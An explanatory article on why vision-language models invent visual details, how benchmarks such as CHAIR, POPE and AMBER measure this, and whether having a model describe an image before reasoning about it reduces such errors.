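# Describing an image before reasoning about it, as a way to reduce invented visual details in vision-language models

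## What vision-language models invent, and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about a scene. Their output sometimes mentions things that are not in the image, errors that researchers call hallucinations. One proposed remedy is to have the model describe what it sees before it works out an answer. Whether this helps depends on what causes the errors, and the way researchers count errors affects whether they can detect an improvement.

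### From picture to text

Most VLMs have three parts, according to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024). An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, called visual tokens. A connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives them in one sequence with the question and writes the answer. Detail can be lost at the first step. Many encoders are based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. This training favours prominent objects over backgrounds, counts and spatial relations. LLaVA, an early open VLM, also shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels.

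The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, write the step as

y_t ~ p( · | v, x, y_<t )

where v stands for the visual tokens, x for the prompt and y_<t for everything the model has written so far. At each step the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary (151,665 entries in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba), and under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, it takes the likeliest one. Nothing in this procedure obliges the next word to come from the picture. The visual tokens are one influence among several. The model's own earlier words are another, so an object that it has wrongly named once sits in the input on the same footing as the objects that are really there.

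### What goes wrong, and why

A hallucinated detail is an object, attribute, count, relation or piece of text that a model's output presents as visible but that is not in the image. Suppose a photo shows a blank chopping board and one green tomato, but no knife. Someone asks a VLM what to put away before a toddler comes in, and the answer includes "the knife beside the tomato". The knife is an invented object, and its position beside the tomato is an invented relation. Calling the tomato red would be an attribute error, reporting two tomatoes would be a count error, and reporting a brand name on the board would be invented text. Failing to mention the tomato would be an omission rather than a hallucinated detail, though an omission can make an answer just as bad.

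The model may have reported a knife because it misread the image and took the dark edge of the board for a blade. Or it may have followed a language prior, which is what it would predict from text alone, regardless of the image. Chopping boards and tomatoes often appear with knives in text, and a question about toddlers makes a sharp object a more likely answer.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tried to separate errors that come from the image from errors that come from the preceding words, using captioning systems older than today's VLMs. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which would have made the same mistake as the captioning system. One system captioned a photo "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The image-only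 model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but not a fork. The text-only model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Systems that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only model's predictions.

The objects that the first generation of VLMs invented also seem to reflect their training data. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared invented objects with object frequencies in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the objects that four VLMs invented were among COCO's ten most common. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear alongside one.

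Cho and Kim examined individual decoding steps as Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned 500 COCO images. The model named at least one absent object in 176 of the captions, at 190 steps in total. At 63.2% of those steps, an object that was in the image was among the model's 50 most likely alternatives. Cho and Kim also compared the highest score of any real object with the highest score of any absent one. Over all tokens, the real objects scored higher, 24.49 to 20.24, but without the image the absent objects did. At the 190 faulty steps, the absent object scored higher even with the image, 36.44 to 32.00. Cho and Kim conclude that language priors can dominate at particular steps even though the visual signal is present. However, adding the image at the faulty steps also raised the absent object's score, from 35.23 to 36.44, so some of these errors may come from misreading the image.

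A related probe runs every step twice, once with the visual input set to zero, and takes the difference between the two log-probabilities of each word. A difference near zero suggests that the word came from the text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used this method in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) and found that the average difference for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.39 in the first half of its captions to 0.07 in the second, so the picture mattered less as the caption went on. The probe is weak at detecting individual invented details. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.588, where 0.5 is chance, in a test on 50 images with a 7-billion-parameter model that was old by 2026.

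*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate the two causes in recent models. It uses 124 generated scenes, each with one object that does not belong there and without one that does, because the researchers erased it. The kitchen scene in the knife example also lacks an expected object. To test for misreading, the researchers crop the picture around the odd object and check whether the model still denies that the object is there. To test for the influence of text, they leave the picture unchanged and put an increasingly confident false statement before the question, up to "I am certain". Each test gives a score out of 100, with higher scores being better.

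| Model | Accuracy (%) | Recognition in cropped views | Resistance to misleading text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.74 | 67.90 | 21.78 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 38.51 | 80.64 | 14.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.66 | 87.50 | 84.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.22 | 88.71 | 81.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.53 | 92.74 | 91.45 |

The first two rows show nearly the same accuracy but different weaknesses. The closed models do far better on resistance to text, but that column doesn't quite measure resistance to language priors. A model may give in to a user who insists on something false about a kitchen without having any prior about kitchens. The cropping score counts only denials of things that are present, so it reflects misreading in general and doesn't directly measure invention.

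### Counting invented objects in captions

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It comes in two forms:

CHAIR_i = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

Their example is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photo without a bench. One of the three objects it mentions is invented, so CHAIR_i is 0.33, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated. A program finds the objects by matching words against a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 categories, then checks them against the image's labels and the captions people wrote for it.

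CHAIR measures only one kind of hallucinated detail, the mention of an object from COCO's 80 categories that is not in the image. It misses wrong colours, counts, positions and lettering, as well as invented objects outside those categories. COCO has a category for knives but none for tomatoes or chopping boards. If the knife were invented, the caption "a knife beside a tomato on a chopping board" would therefore score a CHAIR_i of 1, even if the tomato and chopping board were real, because the knife is the only object counted. CHAIR also does not penalise captions for leaving objects out.

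The result also depends heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues replaced "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image", LLaVA's CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its captions became about 40% longer. The same problem affects any comparison between a model that writes long descriptions and one that does not.

*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, October 2026) identifies another flaw in CHAIR. A caption can name an object without asserting that it is there, as in "a bench for people to sit on" or "no cars are visible", and CHAIR counted about half of such mentions as inventions (46% to 54%, depending on the model). It can therefore mark "No knife is visible" as an error, even though that may be the most useful sentence in a caption of the toddler's kitchen.

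Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4o exclude mentions that don't assert that an object is present, and two human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of its labels. Among the remaining mentions, LLaVA-1.5 invented 28.2%, while four newer open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision-2 families invented between 5.7% and 8.9%. The newer models therefore invent fewer objects, as well as giving fewer wrong answers. CHAIR's false alarms matter more for these models because they make fewer real inventions and hedge and negate more. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5.0% of all object mentions don't assert that an object is present. If CHAIR flags half of those, it adds roughly 2.5 false alarms per hundred mentions, compared with about six real inventions.

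### Asking whether an object is there

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid parsing captions. Models answer yes or no to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. The last method, called "adversarial", targets the language prior. InstructBLIP, the best model in 2023, fell from 88.7% accuracy on random objects to 74.4% on adversarial ones. LLaVA answered yes to 99% of the adversarial questions, so its accuracy was 50.8%, about the same as chance.

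POPE reports accuracy and related scores, which are closely tied to invention because a false "yes" asserts that an absent object is present. The scores cover only whether objects exist, and they leave out anything a model mentions unprompted. A model might answer "no" when asked directly about the knife and still mention one when asked about toddlers. Li and colleagues checked answers against captions and found them consistent. Of 1,445 objects for which MiniGPT-4 answered "no", only five appeared in its captions. But a request for a caption does not steer a model towards a particular object in the way the toddler question does.

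The labels were a bigger problem. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two human labellers re-examine all 500 images. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For official "no" answers, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Some images labelled as containing a motorcycle actually showed a scooter, so a model that hallucinated a motorcycle was marked correct. In other images, COCO's annotators had missed a person behind glass.

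Correcting the labels changed the ranking a good deal. InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth on the main score, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Many models already answered more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, which leaves little room to show improvement.

*SpecLook* (November 2026) describes a system that decides whether one view of an image is enough to answer from. On POPE, 234 of its single-view answers were wrong according to the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 concerned ambiguous cases, and 56 were still wrong. A method that gains a point or two on the original POPE may therefore just be matching more of COCO's labeling errors.

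### Attributes, relations and edited images

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests for a wider range of inventions. Its 1,004 images are labelled for objects, attributes (including number and action) and relations, and it tests both captions and yes/no answers. It also measures how many of the labelled objects a caption covers, so a model that avoids inventions by naming few objects can be identified. The results for GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, show why one measure is not enough. GPT-4V invented only 4.6% of the objects it named, the lowest share of nine models. Yet 30.7% of its captions contained at least one invention, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL, because GPT-4V named more of the objects present (67.1% coverage against 49.4%). The share of captions containing an invention is the more relevant measure for a user who acts on the whole description.

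AMBER's relation questions test only whether two objects touch, so they would not catch an error such as "beside" in place of "behind". AMBER also has no questions about written text.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes text, charts, maps and optical illusions. It has 165 original images and 181 edited versions in which the right answer may change. One edit swaps Delaware and Arizona on a map of the United States, but GPT-4V still answered from the real geography. The researchers call this "language hallucination" and reserve "visual illusion" for cases where the model misreads the image. GPT-4V answered 67.6% of the individual questions correctly, but it got every version of a question right only 31.4% of the time.

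These scores measure answer accuracy, and a wrong answer is weaker evidence of a hallucinated detail here than in POPE. The model may have misperceived the image, for example by misjudging whether two lines are parallel, but it may also have read every bar of a chart correctly and then subtracted wrongly, without inventing any detail.

Newer tests include closed models up to the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 generation. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, put 2,170 questions to a range of models and broke the results down by kind. The table gives the percentage of answers that their main measure counts as hallucinated.

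| Model | Existence | Attribute | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5 | 23.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0 | 28.6 | 30.0 |

Every model here does best on whether an object is present, so tests that ask only about objects overstate how well they all do. A small open model from 2025 also makes fewer existence errors than GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues take results like this as a sign that stronger general ability does not guarantee better grounding in the image. They may be right, but the measure also penalises long answers, and when they checked individual claims instead, Gemini no longer looked much worse than GPT. Models find several images at once harder still. In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy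 and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 64.4%.

### Why accuracy is not a hallucination rate

Accuracy does not measure hallucination, because a VLM can give the right answer while inventing a detail. Suppose someone shows the kitchen photo to a VLM and asks whether a person has been preparing food. "Yes, there is a knife beside the tomato" counts as correct, even though the knife is hallucinated. Accuracy also falls when a VLM makes mistakes that are not hallucinations. Asked whether the red thing on the board is, botanically, a vegetable, it might reply, "It is a tomato, so yes." This identifies the object correctly, but the answer is wrong because a tomato is a fruit.

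Papers often fail to make this distinction, sometimes in what they call a measure. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.702 and a "generic hallucination rate" of 0.298. The two add up to one, as they do after the researchers make the questions harder (0.635 and 0.365), so on these figures the rate is just the share of wrong answers.

A model can also be better than another at identifying objects but worse at answering questions about the image. Li and colleagues compared MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge as well as sight. MiniGPT-4 was better at saying which objects were present, scoring 72.5 to LLaVA's 66.6 on POPE's main measure, but worse at answering the questions, scoring 38.7 to 50.5. They suspect this is because MiniGPT-4 was trained only on captions, while LLaVA was also trained on complex questions. A describe-then-reason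 pipeline could similarly give better answers while its descriptions contain as many invented objects as before, which only checking the descriptions would reveal.

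## What it means to describe first and reason afterwards

In a describe-then-reason pipeline, a model first writes down what an image shows, and a model then works out the answer from that text. With I for the image, q for the question, d for the description and a for the answer, ordinary use of a VLM is a single step, called end-to-end answering:

a = M(I, q)

A pipeline has two steps, each of which comes in two versions:

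d = D(I) or d = D(I, q)

a = R(q, d) or a = R(q, d, I)

The describer D must finish its description d before the reasoner R starts on the question, and d must be about the image, so that a person could check each statement in it by looking. *Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing VLMs, splits the work in much the same way, into a stage that puts visual information into words and a stage that answers from those words. It doesn't require every statement to be checkable, but without that requirement some of the hard cases below have no clear answer.

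### The kitchen photo, answered two ways

Suppose the describer looks at the kitchen photo from the previous section and writes, "A bare chopping board with one green tomato on it." The question is again what to put away before a toddler comes in.

In description-only answering, the reasoner receives that sentence and the question but not the photo, so it can't mistake the dark edge of the board for a blade. It should answer that nothing on the board is sharp. But its input still mentions a chopping board, a tomato and a toddler, the words that made a knife likely in the first place, so a reasoner with a strong language prior may still write "the knife".

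In description-plus-image answering, the reasoner also gets the photo, so it too can misread the edge of the board. But it can notice things the describer left out, such as a peeler lying half under the board. If the describer wrongly writes "a knife beside the tomato", a description-only reasoner cannot detect the error. A reasoner with the photo could check, though the false description is also in its input and may outweigh the picture.

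### Other ways in which pipelines differ

Pipelines also differ in how much information about the question the describer receives and whether it writes free text or fills in a fixed structure.

In *DePlot*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to convert a chart image into its underlying data table, written as text with vertical bars between cells. A large language model then answers questions from the table. The small model isn't given the question, so the same table can be reused for any number of questions about the chart.

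Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, ask a VLM for a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. For the kitchen photo, the graph would contain two objects (board, tomato), one attribute (green) and one relation (on). The same VLM then answers the question using the image and the graph. Mitra and colleagues also include the question when they ask for the graph, because a graph generated from the image alone may contain many details irrelevant to the task.

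Some describers get a hint instead of the question. In one version of Prism, the reasoner reads the question first and writes an extra instruction about what to look for. The describer's prompt in *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025), a study of small VLMs, asks for objects, relationships and any text, then adds "Especially, pay attention to" and a slot for information specific to the question. Such hints should make the description more useful, but they can also carry the language prior into it. For example, a describer told to look out for sharp objects may be more likely to report one that isn't there.

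| System | Reasoner sees the image? | What the describer gets of the question | Form of the description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DePlot, by Liu and colleagues | No | Nothing | Table |
| Prism, by Qiao and colleagues, with a generic instruction | No | Nothing | Free text |
| Prism with a query-specific instruction | No | A hint | Free text |
| Scene graphs, by Mitra and colleagues | Yes | All of it | Objects, attributes and relations |

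A fixed structure is easier to check because each entry makes one claim, but it can't record anything its designer didn't foresee. Free text can record whatever the describer notices, though it leaves room for conjecture, such as "a tomato, ready for slicing".

### Hard cases

A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer. One that begins, "I see a chopping board and a tomato, so there must be a knife," is not a describe-then-reason pipeline, because it combines observation and inference in one sentence instead of reasoning from a finished description.

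A small change can turn such a chain into a pipeline. *Assessing GPT4-V on Structured Reasoning Tasks* (2023) compared an ordinary prompt to reason step by step using the image with a prompt to describe the relevant parts of the image and then reason about them. *LLaVA-CoT* (2024) fixes the order more firmly by having one model write a summary, a caption, its reasoning and a conclusion, each inside its own tags. The user sees only the conclusion. The describe-first prompt and LLaVA-CoT both count as question-aware, description-plus-image pipelines if the model keeps to the order.

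Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, describe a system that is harder to classify. MoCA alternates between blocks of thinking and blocks of "recognition", in which the model may only report what is in the image. In one example, the question is about the cost limit in a property management agreement. The model first reasons about where in the document the figure is likely to be, then reports what it finds there and reasons again. Because the reasoning starts before the description, an expectation can shape what the model reports. On a strict reading, MoCA is therefore not a pipeline and is closer to systems in which the reasoner can trigger another look at the image. Still, the recognition blocks can stand alone as a description, and during training Wang and colleagues give them to a separate text-only model to use in that way.

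A method that falls outside the definition isn't necessarily worse. *Visual Thoughts* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a single caption with visual information that a model records as it reasons. Answer accuracy was about the same for simple scenes, but lower with the caption for complex ones. The paper did not count invented details in this comparison.

Another hard case is a description that already contains the answer. If the question is what colour the tomato is, "one green tomato" answers it, and the reasoner only has to copy "green". This is still a description, because anyone can check it against the photo. "The parent should clear the board" is not a description, because the photo can't show what someone should do.

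In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a text-only reasoner both a caption and a tentative solution from the VLM. Before any extra training, this combination gave the best average accuracy on seven benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science, about seven points above the VLM on its own. The gain can't all be attributed to the description, because the reasoner also had a draft answer to correct. A model meant to describe the image can also start solving the problem when researchers train it on whether the final answer is right.

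The same model can do both steps, because the definition depends on the input at each step. Qiao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as both describer and reasoner on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions can't be answered without the image. It got 61% right, compared with 61.6% when it answered directly from the image. Splitting the work made almost no difference to accuracy there, and the scores don't show whether it changed the number of invented details.

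*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) runs one model through both kinds of pipeline during training. In the first pass, which is description-plus-image answering, the model sees the image and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In the second, which is description-only, it gets only the question and its own description. Because both passes use the same weights, a describer that tends to invent knives on chopping boards is paired with a reasoner that has the same tendency, which makes the reasoner a poor check on the describer.

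### Where the idea came from

The practice of separating description from reasoning is older than today's VLMs. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built a system for CLEVR, a dataset of complicated questions about computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. One part of the system finds the objects and lists the shape, size, colour, material and position of each. Another turns the question into a short program, such as "keep the cylinders, then count them". Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the list.

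Yi and colleagues wanted a system that could handle long chains of reasoning, use less training data and memory, and let people inspect every step. Theirs answered 99.8% of the questions correctly, and its list for one picture takes up less than 100 bytes. Description and reasoning are completely separate here, because the reasoner is a program that uses no information about what usually appears in a picture. If a step in the program receives the wrong type of input, the system picks an answer at random.

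Three years later, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, used the split to draw on a language model's general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-3 accepted only text, so they had other models caption and tag each photo, then gave GPT-3 the captions and tags with the question and 16 worked examples. They tested the system, PICa, on questions that need outside knowledge, such as the warmest temperature at which the weather in a snowy photo can occur. PICa reached 48.0% accuracy, against 39.4% for the best earlier system, which had used the full training set.

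Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler version of PICa with the caption left blank. It still scored 24.2%, compared with 42.0% with captions. A good share of the correct answers thus required no information from the image, which is a reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of how closely a reasoner follows its description.

Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, generalised the approach. They combined the knowledge in models trained on different kinds of data by having the models exchange text, which required no further training and so avoided the expense of retraining very large models. To answer questions about first-person video, their system captions key moments and compiles the captions into a log of events, which a language model uses to answer the questions. When asked why the camera wearer went to the front porch, the system answered that it was to receive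 a package. Zeng and colleagues noted that their image captions often missed details such as the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or the arrangement of objects.

None of these three systems was mainly designed to reduce hallucination. That became a common motive later, once VLMs could answer questions about images directly and sometimes gave answers that included details not in the image.

### The argument in four premises

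*Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) argues for separating description from reasoning to reduce invented visual details. It attributes part of the problem to "language shortcuts", such as a model seeing a TV and assuming there is a remote control, and proposes writing accurate captions separately from the reasoning to keep the reasoning tied to the image. *Vision-SR1* gives similar reasons. The argument rests on four premises.

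| Premise | What goes wrong if it is false | In the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reasoning with the image in view adds details that a plain description would not. | The split has nothing to remove. | The describer reports a knife as readily as an end-to-end model does. |
| 2. The reasoner keeps to the description. | Invented details come back during the reasoning. | The description has no knife, but the reasoner adds one. |
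| 3. The description is faithful: it states nothing false about the image. | The reasoner passes on the describer's inventions. | The describer reports a knife, and the reasoner advises the parent to put it away. |
| 4. The description is sufficient: it contains everything the question needs. | The answer is wrong or empty. | The describer leaves out the peeler, and the reasoner finds nothing sharp or declines to answer. |

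If premises 2 and 3 hold, the answer will contain no invented details, such as a knife that isn't in the image, because the description contains nothing false and the reasoner adds nothing to it. Premise 1 makes this an improvement on end-to-end answering, since the extra step gains nothing if a VLM hallucinates just as much when it describes as when it reasons.

In practice, descriptions contain some errors and reasoners add some details. Describing first therefore reduces invented details only if the describer's inventions that reach the answer, plus whatever the reasoner adds, total less than an end-to-end model would have invented. Premise 2 also has to be looser for description-plus-image answering, because the reasoner may use details from the image that the description lacks. In that case, the premise requires only that the reasoner add nothing the image doesn't support.

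Premise 4 concerns omissions rather than false statements. A description can leave out half the room without saying anything false, and a careful reasoner will then give an incomplete answer or none. Qiao and colleagues found that their reasoners, especially commercial models, often declined to answer because the description gave them too little information. Such a refusal is a bad answer, but it adds no invented details. The researchers counted refusals as failures of perception when testing describers, and replaced them with random guesses when comparing whole systems.

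An insufficient description gives a reasoner the opportunity to invent details. Yang and colleagues show this with a photo captioned "A man flying through the air while riding a snowboard." Asked the colour of the man's jacket, GPT-3 answered black, but the jacket was red. The error required both the caption to omit the colour and GPT-3 to invent one. In another case, the caption described a bedroom without mentioning the colour of its walls, and GPT-3 correctly answered white. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a guess that bedroom walls are usually white. An accuracy score counts the first answer as wrong and the second as right, although premise 2 failed both times.

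*Vision-SR1* confuses premises 3 and 4, which are easy to mix up. It calls a description "faithful" if the model can reach the correct answer from it without the image, and rewards the model for such descriptions. This tests whether the description is sufficient to answer the question, not whether it is true. For the earlier question of whether someone has been preparing food, "A knife beside a tomato on a chopping board" leads to the correct "yes" and earns the reward even if the knife is invented, while a truthful description of the tomato's colour and shape might earn nothing.

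MoCA uses a similar test, in which a text-only "blindfolded" reasoner tries to answer from the recognition blocks. Wang and colleagues correctly describe it as a test of sufficiency. They had three people judge 979 of these texts, and the test's results matched the majority judgment 86.31% of the time. But the people were also judging whether the text was enough to deduce the right answer, so the high agreement doesn't establish that the texts were true.

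### Checking a description against the image

Even if a pipeline answers no better than an end-to-end model, it produces a text that users can compare with the image. Suppose a question about a chart requires adding up several bars. If an end-to-end model gives only a wrong total, the user can't tell whether it misread a bar or added incorrectly. With a table like DePlot's, the user can check the numbers against the bars and then redo the sum.

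Yi and colleagues traced errors this way when they applied their system to scenes from the video game Minecraft, and found that most of its wrong answers came from misperceiving objects largely hidden behind others. Zeng and colleagues also considered it a benefit that non-experts could follow what their system was doing by reading the text its models exchanged.

Another model can check the description against the image or video. *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025) has a video model record its evidence as timestamps, with a description of what happens at each. A second model uses the timestamps to find the stretch of video to compare with each claim. This evaluator detected hallucinations about as well as GPT-4o did. The blindfolded test, by contrast, doesn't use the image, so it can't detect a false detail that happens to support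 the right answer. A model that sees the image can also make mistakes, and if it shares the describer's priors, it may accept the same invented details.

How useful it is to check the description also depends on whether the reasoner sees the image. In description-only answering, the description is the reasoner's only visual evidence. If it is accurate and the answer still mentions a knife that isn't in the photo, the reasoner must have added the knife. In description-plus-image answering, the reasoner may ignore the description and misread the photo, so the answer can mention a knife even when the description passes every check.

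## Whether reasoning adds details that a plain description would not

The first premise is that a VLM invents more details when it reasons with the image in view than when it only describes the image. The cleanest test would show one model the same photos twice, ask for a description and then for a reasoned answer, and count the invented details in each. Researchers have mostly instead compared reasoning models, which have had extra training to write a long chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary VLMs they were trained from.

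### Reasoning models against their base models

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, using five perception benchmarks (MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL). All eight reasoning models did worse overall than their base models. On four benchmarks, the base model scored highest, followed by models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and then by models that had first learned to imitate written examples of reasoning.

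Liu and colleagues treat the lower scores as evidence of more hallucination, but most of these scores measure answer accuracy, which misreadings also lower. In one of their examples, a reasoning model counts three people in a picture of four, a misreading that could just as well occur in a description.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, measured invented details more directly. On AMBER, the reasoning models R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka both hallucinated more than their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also used CHAIR to check the chain of thought and the final answer separately. When the chain named an absent object, most of the final answers did too, and more often than the base model's answers. When the chain named no absent objects, the final answer almost never did. They describe this as a causal analysis, but a cluttered or ambiguous picture could produce errors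 in both places without one causing the other. CHAIR may also overcount hallucinations in chains more than in captions, because it counts objects that are mentioned but not claimed to be present, as in "is there a knife here?", which a model might naturally write while reasoning.

In these comparisons, the reasoning model writes more before it answers, but it also has different weights. The extra training (often on mathematics) may have worsened its perception whether or not it reasons. Liu and colleagues tested a condition called "zerothink", in which the reasoning section is present but empty. Accuracy fell further on both perception and reasoning benchmarks. If the reasoning text were causing the deficit, accuracy on perception questions should have recovered. So, at least for accuracy, the deficit can't come only from what these models write while reasoning.

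### Changing how long a model reasons

Varying the length of reasoning within one model avoids that confusion, because the weights stay the same. Liu and colleagues did it in three ways. They capped the number of tokens the model could spend on reasoning. They stopped the model partway and added the word "Wait", so that it carried on. And they steered its internal state. For the last method they averaged the hidden vectors of long chains and of short chains at each layer, took the difference d, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

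h′ = h + αd, with α between −0.15 and 0.15

A positive α gives longer chains and a negative α shorter ones.

Accuracy generally rose with reasoning length and then fell. Perception benchmarks peaked at short or moderate lengths, while math benchmarks such as MathVista gained from longer chains. The steered runs call for some caution, because pushing hidden vectors far from their usual values in either direction might harm answers regardless of length. But Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern with the other two methods. The fall supports the first premise, but the rise counts equally against it because it means that some reasoning improves perception scores.

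Because the two kinds of task peak at different lengths, a score at any single length can mislead. Liu and colleagues therefore built RH-Bench, a set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on perception, drawn from eight existing benchmarks. GPT-4o marks the open-ended perception answers from 0 to 6, and anything below 3 counts as a hallucination. For each length T they record reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the pairs by R, and take the area under the resulting curve:

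RH-AUC = Σ ½ (R_{i+1} − R_i)(H_{i+1} + H_i)

A high value means that perception holds up at the lengths where reasoning is good.

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | RH-AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ocean-R1-3B | Reinforcement only | 52.8 | 45.6 | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 55.7 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | Reinforcement only | 63.3 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
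| OpenVLThinker-7B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 59.2 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | Reinforcement only | 62.3 | 51.8 | 0.63 |

RH-AUC is a poor guide to how accurately a model perceives images. ThinkLite-VL-7B beats Ocean-R1-3B by more than ten points on perception and nearly five on reasoning, yet has a lower RH-AUC. This is probably because the rescaling removes a model's overall level of performance and leaves only the shape of its trade-off between the two. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that all their models share one base and that they retrained none of them, so their conclusions about training are observational.

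Fang and colleagues retrained models on shortened versions of their own reasoning chains, with the least informative 10% of tokens deleted and the final answers unchanged. Hallucinations fell notably. This is a direct test of shorter reasoning, and the result fits the idea that surplus text does harm, though here too retraining changed the models' weights as well as the length of their reasoning.

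### How a growing text could crowd out the image

The usual explanation is that the image gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the reasoning gets longer. To produce each new token, the model takes a weighted average of information from everything already in its input. Suppose a photo takes up 500 tokens and the question 50, and every token gets equal weight. The photo then gets 91% of the attention when the model starts writing and 32% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Real models don't weight tokens equally, and they could in principle give the image more weight when the next token depends on it. If they don't, their own words and the language prior increasingly influence what comes next. Each sentence about chopping, cooking and toddlers, for example, makes "knife" more likely.

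Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning model gave less attention to visual tokens and more to instruction tokens than its base model did. The shift grew when they extended the model's reasoning. Asked whether a picture contained a grey wall, the model answered correctly at its normal reasoning length and wrongly at the extended one. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports the same decline in visual attention in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and the decline was steeper on mathematical problems than on spotting differences between images. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the 30% of tokens with the least visual attention were hallucinated markedly more often than the rest.

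Attention weights are weak evidence of what caused a model's output. They show where information could have come from, not how much it affected the output. Once a model has written "one green tomato", for example, it can get the colour from those words and no longer needs to attend to the tomato in the image.

The results in *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) are evidence against fading attention to the image as the main cause of hallucination. Across 2,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B attended strongly to the image at the start of its correct answers, and this attention then fell quickly. In wrong answers, attention to the image declined more slowly and stayed higher late in the chain. In a separate set of 270 answers, hallucinated passages were concentrated in the first fifth of the text, though they should come late if fading attention were the main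 cause.

Zhao and colleagues go beyond attention with a probe that scores each word by how much the image raises its log-probability. The score falls over the course of LLaVA-1.5's captions, and also over those of Shikra, another early VLM, where the average dropped from 1.13 in the first half to 0.41 in the second. In a third model, InstructBLIP, the score stayed near zero throughout because of the way its connector handles the image, so the probe is uninformative for that model. Low-scoring tokens were hallucinated more often, at a rate of 1.60% in the lowest-scoring tenth against 0.43% in the second-highest tenth. However, averaging the score over whole sentences predicted errors slightly worse than chance.

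A falling score is also ambiguous. When a caption mentions the tomato a second time, the model can predict the word from the first mention, so the score is low even though the tomato is in the image.

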